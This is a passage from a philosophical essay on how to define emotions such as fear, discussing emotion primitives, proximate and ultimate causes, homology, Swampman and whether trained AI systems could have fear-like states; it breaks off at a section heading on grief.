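Adolphs now excludes hunger, thirst and pain because they are not about a stimulus in the environment, whereas fear may be about a predator. He also excludes startle because he considers it too undifferentiated, and moods because they do not come in short episodes. These exclusions fit ordinary usage fairly well. But being about something in the environment is not one of the four primitives, and anyone who adds it must explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Scarantino explains this by the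 history of selection, so adding the condition could make the definition depend on history, which a definition by present features was meant to avoid. Adolphs and Andler object that feelings cannot separate emotions from hunger, but the four primitives cannot either.

Pain raises the same difficulty. In a study that Adolphs describes, researchers filmed the faces of mice and used a computer to sort their expressions into groups. They studied states that included pain and tasting bitter and sweet things, and found evidence of intensity, persistence and generalization. Adolphs doubts that these states are emotions. If he is right, most of the primitives can occur together in states that are not emotions.

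A brief surprise causes the opposite problem, because the list may exclude it. Surprise may be pleasant, unpleasant or neither, and the longer list seems to require an emotion to last for seconds or minutes, which would rule out a surprise that lasts half a second. Yet Adolphs and Andler give surprise as an example of a short-lived emotion. They could require only that the state outlast its stimulus, or they could say that surprise has enough of the other features, but either change makes it easier for other states to qualify.

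A thermostat could have all four primitives in a minimal form, yet hardly anyone would say it was afraid of the cold. It could store recent cold as a level that slowly drains away, like the flies' agitation, so that it keeps heating for a while after a draught stops and heats more after a stronger draught. It would have a rudimentary kind of valence if it warmed a cold room and cooled a hot one. Generalization requires more than one kind of input and output, but an engineer could connect the thermostat to window sensors and a weather forecast, and let it close the blinds and send warnings. It would even pass the test based on the body clock, since changing the stored level would change all its outputs together.

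Anderson and Adolphs could accept that the thermostat has the primitives but deny that it has an emotion. They call the primitives building blocks, and think these probably evolved independently to serve several purposes before brains combined them into emotions. But then we need to know what else the combination requires. Adolphs also finds borderline cases in nature, such as the states behind birds' courtship rituals, which persist and have valence but tend to be all or none and respond only to specific triggers. He thinks where we draw the line may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery".

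### Definition or evidence?

Hunger and the thermostat are counterexamples only if the features are supposed to define emotion. Adolphs and Andler deny this: "We are not defining or characterizing emotions". They are proposing a method for studying emotions and think it is too early to define them. The method is to infer emotions from their causes and effects, without claiming that emotions are nothing more than what has those causes and effects. The features are then evidence of emotion, as being clear and tasteless is evidence that a liquid is water, and some states with all the features may not be emotions.

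Anderson and Adolphs went further in 2014 and argued that a robot without central emotion states would lack emotions "by definition". *Animal emotion* accordingly treats their proposal as a prescriptive definition of animal emotion, based on key features of human emotions. Other researchers are more cautious. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* says that some write "fear-like" to stay neutral about what animals feel, and that Joseph LeDoux prefers to speak of "survival circuits" in animals.

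In a published comment on Adolphs and Andler, Scarantino objects to how they compiled their list. He considers its features "folk psychological platitudes", things everybody already believes about emotions. Adolphs and Andler did compile the list by looking for what clear examples of emotions, as ordinarily understood, have in common, so it cannot show that the ordinary category is a good one for science. Scarantino thinks the category is not a good one. He compares it to the everyday notion of a heavenly body, which gave astronomers a starting point but which they had no reason to preserve. He expects to need at least two theories, one for intense, short-lived emotions that many species share and another for milder, longer-lasting emotions that depend on language and are unique to humans.

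Adolphs and Andler reply that folk psychology only provides a starting list, which science will refine. They also suspect that people have fewer platitudes about emotions than about beliefs and desires. Everyone knows that someone who expects rain and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, but few of our beliefs about emotions are so definite. They see no need for two theories, because intensity and duration vary continuously. This is a fair answer about intensity and duration, but it does not address emotions that depend on language. They are willing, however, to depart from ordinary usage. They are inclined to say that the awe people feel when listening to music may not be an emotion if it lacks the listed features.

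Someone who wants a causal-role definition could start from what the features enable a creature to do. Persistence and scalability describe how a state behaves, but Cummins's notion of function requires a contribution to some capacity. Adolphs suggests such a capacity when he writes that emotions control behaviour where reflexes would be too rigid and deliberate action too slow. He thinks an engineer would build features like persistence and scalability into an artificial system for this purpose. We could therefore define an emotion as a state that lets a creature respond quickly, but not rigidly, to a certain kind of challenge by taking priority over its slower ways of choosing what to do. The thermostat does not meet this definition because it has no slower way of choosing. A momentary surprise could meet it, but so could intense hunger, which also counted as an emotion on Simon's account.

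This would still define only emotion in general, not what makes one emotion fear and another disgust. Adolphs and Andler expect some emotions to differ in the values of their features; sadness, for instance, lasts longer than fear. But they do not think this is enough, and recommend asking what each emotion does in the creature's life and environment. For animals, they expect much of the answer to come from evolutionary history, and they argue that even an exact duplicate of a person would have no emotions without that history. For robots, they would look to engineering instead.

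## Does the reason an emotion evolved settle what it is?

Adolphs and Andler expect evolutionary history to explain much of what each animal emotion does, and Scarantino makes that history part of the definition of fear. Both accounts move from why animals have an emotion to a claim about what it is. The distinction biologists draw between kinds of cause helps us judge whether this step is sound.

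### Proximate and ultimate causes

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gives four causes for why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. The warbler eats insects, so it would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic make-up, lacking in the screech owl nesting next to it, that leads it to respond to certain cues. The days had become short enough to make it ready to migrate, and a cold air mass with northerly winds arrived that day.

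Mayr calls the short days and the cold, which act on the bird's physiology, the *proximate* causes of its departure. He calls the lack of winter food and the warbler's genetic make-up *ultimate* causes, which natural selection built into warblers over thousands of generations. A proximate explanation describes a present mechanism, while an ultimate explanation appeals to evolutionary history and survival value.

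Mayr thought that biologists often argued because one side meant proximate causes and the other meant ultimate ones. Early writers, for example, said that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land. That can be true even though, as Jacques Loeb pointed out, the youngest tadpoles, which cannot live on land, will grow legs if you feed them thyroid gland.

### Four answers about fear of predators

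Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), made a finer division in 1963. As Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, explains, he took three problems from Julian Huxley and added development. Suppose a rat freezes when it notices a cat. Tinbergen's four questions might get these answers:

1. *What mechanism causes it?* Brain circuits that include the amygdala respond to signs of the cat. They stop the rat moving, change its heart rate and release stress hormones.
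2. *How did it develop in this rat?* The rat's genes and early growth produced the circuits. Experience then added triggers, such as a sound that once came before pain.
3. *What is its survival value?* A cat is less likely to notice a rat that keeps still, so the rat is more likely to live and breed.
4. *How did it evolve?* Rats inherited the circuits, in modified form, from earlier vertebrates. Selection preserved them because ancestors that reacted this way left more offspring.

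All four answers can be true at once, and they overlap. Mayr thought that selection favours animals that immediately react correctly to an enemy and also animals that can learn to react better, so part of the fourth answer explains the second. Taborsky objects that survival value is one of the things that drive evolution, not a separate matter. Tinbergen called his own classification "pragmatic rather than logical".

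### Useful now or selected in the past

The question of survival value in the rat is easy to confuse with the question of past selection, because "ultimate" covers both. Nobody can experiment on a species' ancestors, but Tinbergen insisted that the survival value of a living species' traits is as open to experiment as their mechanisms are. He and his colleagues ran such experiments on black-headed gulls, which remove eggshells from their nests, apparently to keep the nests hidden.

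Griffiths (2006), in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, distinguishes an *adaptation*, which evolved by natural selection, from an *adaptive trait*, which now makes its owners fitter than their rivals. If rats settle on an island without predators, their fear is still an adaptation, but it only reduces the time they spend feeding. A useful new mutation produces a trait that is adaptive but not yet an adaptation.

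Past selection gives fear its selected-effects function. Fear's present survival value is a causal-role function, relative to the capacity to survive and reproduce. A theorist who says that fear is "for" survival may therefore mean either function.

### What each answer suggests about definition

Someone persuaded by the first answer might define fear by its circuits, or by the role those circuits now play. These definitions differ because an animal could have quite different circuits that play the same role.

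The developmental answer leads towards constructionism, the view that fear depends on categorising a feeling as fear. People have to acquire the concept of fear, so on this view a rat that never acquires it is never afraid, whatever happens in its amygdala. Kurth (2018), in *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?*, objects that constructionism relies so heavily on felt experience and everyday concepts that it picks out the wrong cases and gets the functions of emotions wrong.

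The third answer is that fear is whatever state now helps an animal survive danger. This is the least promising definition, because it implies that the island rats would no longer be afraid when a shadow made them freeze, even though nothing in their brains had changed. A defender could reply that the state *would* help if a predator came, but that defines fear by what the state can do rather than by its survival value where the rats now live.

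Fear could be defined by its evolutionary history in two ways. It could be a state selected for escaping danger, which is roughly Scarantino's view. Or it could be a state inherited from a certain ancestral state, regardless of what it was selected for, which is the kind of view Paul Griffiths defends for some emotions.

### Griffiths on affect programs

Griffiths set out his view in the 1997 book *What Emotions Really Are* and restated it in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*. He starts from what scientists need from a category. He calls a category a *natural kind* if studying some of its members is a reliable way to learn about the rest. Diamond is a natural kind, but jade is not, because people use the word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which geologists have to study separately. Griffiths thinks that "emotion", like "jade", covers different kinds of things that need separate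 study.

Some emotions are *affect programs*, or basic emotions. These are brief, highly automatic responses that start early in perception, depend on ancient brain structures and occur in all human cultures. Suppose somebody pokes you hard in the back in a nightclub queue. You spin round with a threatening face and a body ready for violence, and only then see that a stranger has tripped. These responses are also insensitive to much of what you know. A cockroach in your drink may disgust you even if you know it has been sterilised.

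Other emotions, such as the guilt of someone reflecting on a failing marriage, are slower and use more of what we know. Griffiths calls these complex emotions, and tentatively adds a third group that depends on cultural scripts. He suspects that even "fear" covers more than one kind of state. Alarm at a bear and months of dread about losing a job are both responses to danger, but they may have little else in common.

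Griffiths classifies affect programs by *homology*, in which different species share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor. He contrasts this with *analogy*, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits because they face similar problems. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, which both groups inherited from a common ancestor, but only analogous as wings, because the two groups evolved flight separately.

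Griffiths prefers homology because psychologists want to discover mechanisms. There are many ways to solve the same problem, so analogous traits usually look less alike the more closely we examine them. Homologous traits tend to have similar mechanisms even where their functions have changed. A chimpanzee's threat display looks very different from human anger, but the same muscles produce both, in a matching order. Likewise, researchers have learned much about human fear from the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's work on rats.

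On this view, a state must have the right history to be a basic emotion, but it need not have a selected function. Harmful mutations in two species can be homologous even though selection never favoured either of them. Griffiths also argues that claims about selected functions depend on homology. To have such a function, a trait must belong to a lineage in which selection favoured it. Hearts do not reproduce themselves, so they form a lineage only because we can identify a parent's heart and its offspring's heart as the same organ, which is already a judgement of homology. Similarly, before we can say that selection favoured fear because it helped animals escape, we need a way to identify the same state across generations.

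Neander argues that homology alone cannot define biologists' categories. These categories include abnormal cases, such as hearts that cannot pump, so she thinks they must refer to selected functions. Griffiths replies that ancestry is enough to make a diseased heart a heart, though we can't tell from ancestry alone that the heart is failing.

Neander also thinks that biologists use changes in selected function to decide where one trait ends and another begins. Her example is a part of the gill arch in early fish that became a jaw bone and later a bone in the mammalian ear. Griffiths answers that the jaw bone already helps lizards to hear, and that anatomists distinguished the bones by their form. The dispute matters for emotions too. If disgust at cheats developed out of disgust at disease, Griffiths could treat it as a modified form of the same emotion. Tybur and colleagues, who distinguish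 kinds of disgust by their functions, would still count the two as separate systems.

Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that even the basic emotions are natural kinds, and in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* she reviews evidence against the assumption that emotions such as anger and fear have their own causal mechanisms in the brain. If she is right, there may be no single fear program whose ancestry we could trace. The rat research doesn't settle the matter. LeDoux prefers to call the circuits in animals "survival circuits", and rats and people could share such a circuit by descent without it being fear.

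### The octopus and the machine

An octopus that squirts ink and jets away from a predator may be in a state that does much the same job as our fear. Griffiths nevertheless treats fear in the rat and fear in the octopus as merely analogous, like the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately. The octopus may still have something worth calling fear. Biologists can group responses to danger by what they achieve, just as they group wings, and that category may be useful in ecology. But we could infer little about how the octopus's brain works from a discovery about the rat's amygdala.

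The answer can also depend on the level of description. Vertebrate eyes and insects' compound eyes are not homologous as eyes, but they share genetic mechanisms that may be older than either. Parts of the octopus's response could be homologous to parts of ours in the same way.

A machine that behaves as if it were afraid has no ancestor in common with us, so on Griffiths's view its state is not the basic emotion of fear. This problem is separate from the historical obstacle, because even if training counted as selection and gave the machine's state the function of reaching safety, the state would not descend from vertebrate fear.

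Griffiths values homology, or shared descent, as a basis for classification because it lets us apply what we know about one case to others. But if engineers copied the rat's fear circuits into a robot in great detail, much of what we know about rats would apply to the robot too. It would be odd to exclude the robot only because its circuits came from engineers.

Griffiths's later work makes history less central. On a *developmental* approach to homology, traits are the same if they are instances of the same developmental phenomenon. This explains how two vertebrae in one spine can be homologous although neither descends from the other. Griffiths notes that such categories are not essentially historical. They would still exclude most machines, which do not develop as animals do.

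The definitions therefore disagree about which creatures can be afraid:

| Fear is a state that… | Rat | Octopus | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| now plays a certain role | Yes | Yes, if its state plays that role | Yes, if its state plays that role |
| results from applying a concept of fear to a feeling | Not without the concept | Not without the concept | Only with both the feeling and the concept |
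| was selected for escaping danger | Yes | Yes, if selection favoured it for that | Only if training counts as selection |
| descends from ancestral vertebrate fear | Yes | No | No |

Two people who both define fear by its evolutionary history may disagree about whether an octopus can be afraid, because the octopus's state could have a long history of selection for escape and still lack the ancestry that one of them requires.

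### Can an explanation be part of a definition?

There is a simple argument against every historical definition of emotion. To look for an ultimate explanation of why animals have fear, we must already know which state we are asking about, just as Mayr had to know what migration was before he could ask why the warbler migrated. We therefore can't learn what fear is from that explanation. Scarantino uses Tinbergen's questions to make a related argument against Adolphs and Andler's claim that an exact duplicate of a person would lack emotions.

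The argument shows that we need a way to pick out fear before we know its history, but history could still be part of what fear is. People could pick out water long before they knew what made it water. Similarly, biologists often use similarities in form and activity as evidence that two parts are homologous, but the parts are homologous because of their common ancestry, at least on the usual evolutionary approach. A closer look can then overturn the first grouping, as it did when anatomists realised that a bone in the mammalian ear was a modified jaw bone.

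Biologists also classify some things by selected function. Griffiths' example is "wing", which groups parts with different ancestries that selection shaped for flight. A defender of selected effects can say that "fear" is like "wing", while Griffiths treats basic fear more like the forelimb. Neither comparison shows that fear must be a historical category. Biologists use many other kinds of category, and Griffiths himself says that anatomists and physiologists mostly study what parts now do.

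A related worry is that a selected-effects definition makes the evolutionary explanation trivial. If fear is by definition a state selected for escape, then "fear evolved because it helped animals escape" is true by definition. But researchers can still identify a state by its circuits and bodily changes and then find out whether selection favoured it for escape. If it did not, the theorist would have to conclude either that the state is not fear or that the definition is wrong.

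Explaining why an emotion evolved doesn't by itself establish how to define it. Someone who wants to define fear by its history needs a further reason, such as Griffiths's claim that grouping states by descent leads to better predictions about mechanisms. That reason is strongest for the brief responses that vertebrates share, and much weaker for emotions that may not have a single mechanism or a long ancestry.

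### When the two kinds of cause interact

Some biologists think Mayr separated the two kinds of cause too sharply. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, argue that his distinction has had bad effects as well as good ones, and connect it to current disputes about development and cooperation. Taborsky cites their work to support the point that proximate and ultimate causes can feed back on each other. For instance, if animals learn to avoid a new predator, more of them may survive, and this could change the inherited tendencies that selection then favours. Learning is then part of the evolutionary explanation of their fear as well as the developmental one.

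This criticism makes it harder to keep Tinbergen's questions apart, but it does little to settle how to define fear. Even if learning shaped the selection of a response, we can still ask whether a creature without that history could be afraid. The criticism also counts against the assumption that a definition must be based on either learning or evolution, but not both, since the history that gave a state its function may include both.

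## Would an instant duplicate of a person have emotions?

Anyone who defines fear by its evolutionary history has to say whether a creature with no history could have it. Donald Davidson made one such creature famous in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). He imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It moves into his house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy articles.

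Suppose Swampman meets a bear on its way out of the swamp. It trembles, its heart races and it runs, just as Davidson would have done. The case then provides an argument against selected-effects definitions of fear:

1. None of Swampman's states has a selected-effects function, because nothing selected them.
2. Swampman is afraid of the bear.
3. Therefore, a creature can be afraid without being in a state that has such a function, and no selected-effects definition of fear is right.

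A similar argument challenges definitions by descent, since Swampman has no ancestors either. The first premise is hard to deny, at least when Swampman has only just appeared. People who want to keep a historical definition therefore have to deny either that Swampman is afraid or that an imaginary case can refute their definition.

Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and he did not see how it could have any thoughts. Millikan had described an accidental double three years earlier and concluded that it would have "no fears, and no hopes". In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she explains that Davidson was concerned with the replica's lack of past dealings with the world, whereas she was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary past. A duplicate can start dealing with the world at once, but it can never acquire an evolutionary past. Christopher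 Boorse had reached the opposite conclusion in 1976 about a population of rabbits that comes together by accident. He thought we could still say what their organs were for.

### The exchange in *Emotion Review*

Adolphs and Andler also deny that an exact duplicate of a person would have emotions, which is surprising because they define emotions by what they do. They argue that we cannot know a state's role without an account of where it came from, whether through evolution, learning or engineering. The duplicate would claim to have emotions and would be indistinguishable from the person in behaviour and physiology, but there would be no fact about what any of its states was for.

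Defenders of selected-effects definitions borrow a comparison from Davidson. A dermatologist may be unable to distinguish a chemical burn from sunburn, but a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. The comparison shows that a state's past can determine what kind of state it is. It does not show that fear is such a state, because "fear", unlike "sunburn", does not obviously name a cause.

Adolphs and Andler accept engineering as a history that can give a state its function, so on their view a robot built quite differently from us might have emotions, but a perfect duplicate of a person would not.

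In a published comment, Scarantino objects that Adolphs and Andler "cannot have it both ways". Their alien scientists infer emotions from what people and animals now do, so they would infer the same emotions in the duplicate. If the aliens can learn an emotion's function from such observations, the duplicate has emotions. If only past selection can give an emotion its function, the duplicate has none. But then the aliens can't learn the function by watching present behaviour, because a state may no longer do what it was selected for, or may do something useful that it was never selected for. Scarantino asks why the aliens would care about history when they only want to explain behaviour.

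Scarantino suspects that Adolphs and Andler have confused the question of what an emotion now does for an animal with the question of how it evolved, two of Tinbergen's four questions. We can answer the first without answering the second. He calls this great news, because it is much harder to discover a history of selection than to infer a hidden state from behaviour.

Scarantino objects to the combination of views, not to the conclusion about the duplicate. His own 2014 definition of fear requires a selected function, so it also implies that a new duplicate would not be afraid.

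Adolphs and Andler reply that they do not have to choose between the two notions of function, because both are useful. Scientists can explain how an emotion works by its present causes and effects, but, like Millikan, Adolphs and Andler think that malfunction depends on history. When a laboratory rat learns to fear a tone, its fear does not help it survive in the experiment. The fear may help the experimenter publish a paper, but that is not its function. We make sense of it by assuming that the same state helped rats in the wild. Adolphs and Andler add that scientists never meet instant duplicates. In animals with an ordinary past, what an emotion does now is a fair guide to what it used to do, so a list of present features is a sensible place to start.

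This explains how the aliens could learn about functions by watching animals, but it does less to support the verdict on the duplicate. If we need history only to say when fear malfunctions, the duplicate might still have fear, though of a kind that could not malfunction. Adolphs and Andler also say that, without a history, only a physical identity theory could ground the duplicate's emotions, so that its brain state would count as fear just because of its physical make-up. But a causal-role theorist needs only the state's causes and effects, and the duplicate has the relevant dispositions before any bear appears, since the sight of one would set its heart racing and make it run.

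Part of their case is also about what we could know. They write that we would be "unable to tell" whether the duplicate was remembering anything or having an emotion, but this does not imply that it wasn't. In their reply, they are more careful and deny that the duplicate has "those states that we can individuate as emotions". This fits better with their refusal to say what emotions really are.

### The duplicate's first minute

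Adolphs and Andler concede that the duplicate's situation might quickly change once it has a history of interaction with the world, "however brief".

Selection requires something to persist or spread because of its effects, and interaction alone does not meet this requirement. A boulder interacts with the hillside it rolls down, but it has none of its features because of what those features do.

Suppose the bear appears ten seconds after the duplicate does, and the duplicate is safe in a hut within its first minute. It has now seen a bear and formed a real memory, so it has begun to acquire the past that Davidson thought it lacked. It could recognise the bear if they met again. But when the duplicate started running, it had its tendency to run from bears purely by chance, and no process had yet preserved that tendency for its useful effects.

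Once the duplicate has escaped, its history includes something closer to selection. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that what counts as success for a system depends on what stabilised its behaviour in the past. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists the three stabilising processes that Shea discusses: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the persistence of an individual. Running away saved the duplicate's life, so its tendency to run still exists partly because it led to safety. If that is enough, the tendency has acquired a function within a minute, which it would not have done if the duplicate had spent that minute out of danger.

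Shea himself seems to require more than a single escape. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), he accepts that a new Swampman's states would have no settled content, but thinks they could acquire it as Swampman learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure.

However much history a historical theorist requires for fear, the duplicate's terror at the first bear it meets will not count as fear, but its terror at some later bear will, even if no one, including the duplicate, could notice a difference. Some theorists may accept this, since they already accept a similar result for a useful new enzyme.

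Adolphs and Andler have a further problem, because they wanted to use history to judge when an emotion has gone wrong, and a minute of history provides very little basis for that. If Davidson had been terrified of harmless spiders, his duplicate would be too. If it met a spider in its first minute, nothing in its past would make this terror a malfunction. Adolphs and Andler say a brief history helps because we could begin to make sense of the duplicate's states by observing how it interacts with its surroundings. This is a good way to discover causal-role functions, but the duplicate had those before anyone observed it.

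### Can an imaginary creature refute a definition?

Most of the literature on Swampman is about thought and representation, but much of it applies equally to emotions. Defenders of selected effects usually reply that an imaginary case cannot refute a theoretical definition, a point Millikan illustrated with water.

Millikan develops this answer with the idea of a *real kind*, which is much like Griffiths's natural kind but stresses that the members must resemble one another for a good reason. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit genes copied from a common stock and selection removes most harmful changes. Human beings are a real kind for the same reason, and Millikan thinks that beliefs, desires and thoughts are too.

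Swampman and Davidson also resemble each other for a good reason, since they have the same inner structure. But Swampman resembles the rest of us only because he resembles Davidson. Humans generally salivate by reflex, so Davidson probably does, and if Davidson does, Swampman does too. Millikan accepts this reasoning but denies that anything about human beings as such explains why Swampman salivates. There also could not be a science of swamp people in general, because each possible swamp person differs by a single molecule from some other accidental object, and a long enough series of such steps leads to an accidental elephant or Eiffel Tower.

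Neander makes a similar point about species. Biologists count something as a cow only if it descends from cows, so an accidental "Swampcow" would not be a cow even if it were built like one. Likewise, Neander thinks the theory that best accounts for the mental states of real creatures should decide whether Swampman has any.

An ordinary person's fear comes with an evolutionary past, an individual past, a certain organisation of the brain and certain ways of responding to the world. A new Swampman has only the brain organisation and the responses, and we could decide whether to call that "fear". Millikan compares this to William James's story about campers who argued over whether a man had "gone around" a squirrel. The man had circled the tree, but the squirrel had moved too, always keeping its belly towards him, so both sides were right in different senses of the phrase. Millikan argues that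 the choice about "fear" still matters to science, because only the category with a history supports generalisations about human beings.

Peter Schulte objected in 2020 to the analogy between defining mental states by their history of selection and identifying water with H2O. Chemists identify water with H2O because its molecular structure explains how it behaves. Water also covers 71 per cent of the earth, but that is not what makes it water. A history of selection does not seem to explain how mental states behave now, since Swampman's states would behave the same way without one.

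Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, replies that Schulte is looking for the wrong explanation. For Papineau, the essence of a kind is whatever explains why the same properties keep turning up together in different instances. It may or may not be something inside each instance:

- Samples of water share a boiling point, a density and much else because they have the same molecular structure.
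- Tigers share many features because they descend from the same founding population, just as copies of *Moby Dick* have the same words because they come from one original.
- Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses and can swoop because selection shaped each of them, separately, to catch insects in the air.

Sophisticated eyes have evolved independently dozens of times. Papineau thinks that the systems animals use to represent the world have a lot in common, even when they evolved separately, because selection shaped all of them to fit behaviour to circumstances. He therefore takes this kind of selection to be the essence of representation, and concludes that Swampman would definitely not represent anything.

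To apply this argument to fear, we would have to show that selection for escaping danger has given distantly related animals states with many features in common. The emotion primitives found in flies are some evidence for this. But common descent may better explain why fear is similar in rats and people, which would instead support Griffiths's way of classifying basic emotions. Papineau also concedes that we can productively analyse representation without a historical notion of function, and that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. His argument therefore gives us much more reason to mention history when we explain why fear-like states recur across the animal kingdom than when we explain how fear works in a particular animal.

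His earlier view was more permissive. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau recalls a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people, given that they had no beliefs or desires. Papineau thought it clearly wrong, and concluded that we care about the role a state plays in someone's life, not about its history. He now said that teleosemantics claims only that states with a history of selection play the roles of belief and desire in the actual world. The theory can allow that other states might play those roles in an imaginary world, and that swamp people would have beliefs and desires there. But it would be false if there were actually plenty of swamp people.

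### Random genomes and blind tests

Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, tries to replace the lightning with something geneticists could do. A computer generates a random string of 0s and 1s and turns each pair of digits into one of the four letters of DNA: 00 into A, 01 into T, 10 into G and 11 into C. A machine builds the corresponding DNA, and researchers put it into a cell that can grow into a complete organism. Nearly every attempt fails, but one might produce a human-like baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman. If the researchers had copied Davidson's DNA, the baby's traits would inherit their functions from his, but Randoman's DNA is not a copy of anyone's.

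The procedure breaks no laws of nature, but it is not much more realistic than the lightning. A human genome has about three billion letters, so the chance of producing any particular one is about 1 in 10 to the power of 1.8 billion. Sebastián thinks this improbability should not affect our judgement of the case. More importantly, unlike Swampman, Randoman grows up. By the time he runs from a bear, he has years of learning behind him but no evolutionary past. The case therefore counts only against theories that require natural selection for at least some mental states, which are the theories Sebastián means to attack.

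He poses a dilemma for them. If we can fully explain what Randoman does without supposing that he represents anything, we can explain our own behaviour in the same way, and representation is no longer of much interest. If we can't, then Randoman does represent things, and representation doesn't require natural selection. A defender might say that Randoman has only a substitute, "representation*", which explains the same behaviour but doesn't require an evolutionary history. But we have representation* too, because we share with Randoman everything that doesn't depend on evolution. The same argument applies to fear. If "fear*" fully explains why Randoman runs from the bear, it also explains why we do.

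Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees with Millikan that Swampman fails as a counterexample. To use it as one, we would first have to show that Swampman has representations, and a theory of representation is supposed to settle that. Richmond instead treats the case as an *illustration*, which tests whether an explanation relies on some feature by taking the feature away. Similarly, if an animal can still perform a task after losing part of its brain, neuroscientists infer that the part was probably not needed for the task. Researchers have also learned how toads detect prey by showing them cardboard cutouts, and the fact that the cutouts are not worms is no objection to the method.

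In a thought experiment, Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and the researchers don't know who is who. They use questionnaires, brain scans and computer models to study how their subjects remember things and find their way around. Richmond sees no way in which the second laboratory would be less successful, and concludes that explanations of this kind do not rely on a history of selection. If we should define a scientific concept by its role in explanations, we should leave that history out of the definition of representation.

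Some theorists would say that Swampman acquires a history of selection as soon as it starts learning. Richmond answers that we could examine it in the laboratory before it has learned anything. And if a morning's learning is enough, these theorists have to explain why they also thought evolution mattered.

Both laboratories could study fear equally well. They could time how long their subjects stayed agitated after seeing a bear and check whether a closer bear agitated them more, and they would get the same results. They would get different answers if they asked why their subjects had this state in the first place. Richmond sets such questions aside because explanations of how someone remembers or navigates do not aim to answer them. Papineau would say that a theory of natural kinds has to answer something like them, so the two disagree partly about what a definition is for.

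### Feeling, content and emotion

We can ask three separate questions about Swampman: whether it feels anything, whether its states are about anything, and whether any of them are emotions.

Many philosophers think that what people feel depends only on their present physical state. If so, Swampman feels whatever Davidson would have felt on seeing the bear. Fred Dretske disagreed. He thought that experience is a kind of representation and that representation needs a history, so Swampman would feel nothing. But someone can accept that representation needs a history and deny that feeling does. Papineau considered this answer when his student asked about eating swamp people, but it did not settle the question, because most people who eat meat think that cows have feelings too.

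Another question is whether Swampman's alarm has content, meaning that it is really about the bear, or about danger. Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact replica of his Toyota Tercel. He held that the replica's fuel gauge would not represent the amount of fuel in the tank, because it would not have the function of indicating that amount. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* extends the idea to brains. Davidson's brain built its model of his house through contact with the house. Swampman's brain has the same structure by luck, and using it to get around is like using a rock that happens to be the same shape as the house. We may find it convenient to say that Swampman believes the kitchen is on the left, but strictly speaking this "belief" is neither true nor false. The paper still argues that Swampman has perceptions, beliefs and desires, although they lack genuine content.

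One could say that Swampman, Davidson's imagined instant duplicate of himself, is afraid but that its fear is not strictly about anything. Whether this makes sense depends on the theory of emotion. On a feeling theory, Swampman is afraid if it feels the way Davidson would feel when afraid. If fear involves judging something to be dangerous, Swampman can be afraid only if its states have content. If fear is an urge to get away that takes priority over everything else, Swampman has it, unless we add, as Scarantino does, that past selection must have given the urge its function.

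Someone who accepts a selected-effects definition but thinks that feelings depend only on the present state of the brain has to say that Swampman is overcome by a feeling of terror and can think only of escape, but is not afraid. The position is consistent, but this implication is a serious problem for a definition meant to match the ordinary meaning of "fear".

### How a trained AI system differs from Swampman

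Landau and Keren use Swampman to ask whether large language models represent anything, since these models are highly organised but did not evolve. Unlike Swampman, however, a trained model is not organised as it is by accident. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a process of selection, although it notes that training, unlike random mutation, adjusts a model's internal settings in the direction that reduces its errors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds it less clear that models undergo the relevant kind of selection. In any case, we can at least begin to explain why a trained model has the states it has, which Adolphs and Andler thought was impossible for the duplicate. They allow robots an engineered history, which could presumably include training.

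A file of random numbers that happened to match all of a trained model's parameters would be a closer machine counterpart to Swampman than an ordinary copy of the model. A model running on those numbers would produce the same outputs as the trained one, but its states would have no selected-effects functions. An ordinary copy is more like a baby cloned from Davidson's DNA, and would inherit whatever functions the original had.

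In another respect, Swampman is a much better candidate for fear than any AI system. It is physically identical to a person who can be afraid, so anyone who defines fear by what fear now does can conclude straight away that Swampman can be afraid too. With a language model, they would first have to find out what states it has and what those states do. Even if Swampman can be afraid, this shows only that fear does not require a history.

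Unlike Swampman, AI systems also cannot be dismissed as imaginary. Papineau allows a theory to overrule our judgement about a few actual cases if this makes the theory simpler or more unified, but he thinks it needs a very good reason to overrule our judgement about many. If many AI systems turned out to have states that fully played the role of fear, and training did not count as selection, they would be the numerous real counterexamples that he said would refute a theory like his.

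## Is grief an emotion without a selected function?

Defenders of selected effects can dismiss Swampman as imaginary, but grief is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as an example of a long-lived emotion. Yet grief seems to come too late to be useful. Fear can get you away from a bear, whereas grief cannot bring back the dead, and it may leave you unable to eat, sleep or work. This suggests an argument against selected-effects definitions:

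1. Grief is an emotion.
2. Selection never favoured grief for any of its effects.
3. Therefore, a state can be an emotion without having a selected-effects function.

If premise 2 is false, selected-effects definitions survive this test, but that does not make them right.

### Byproducts and exaptations

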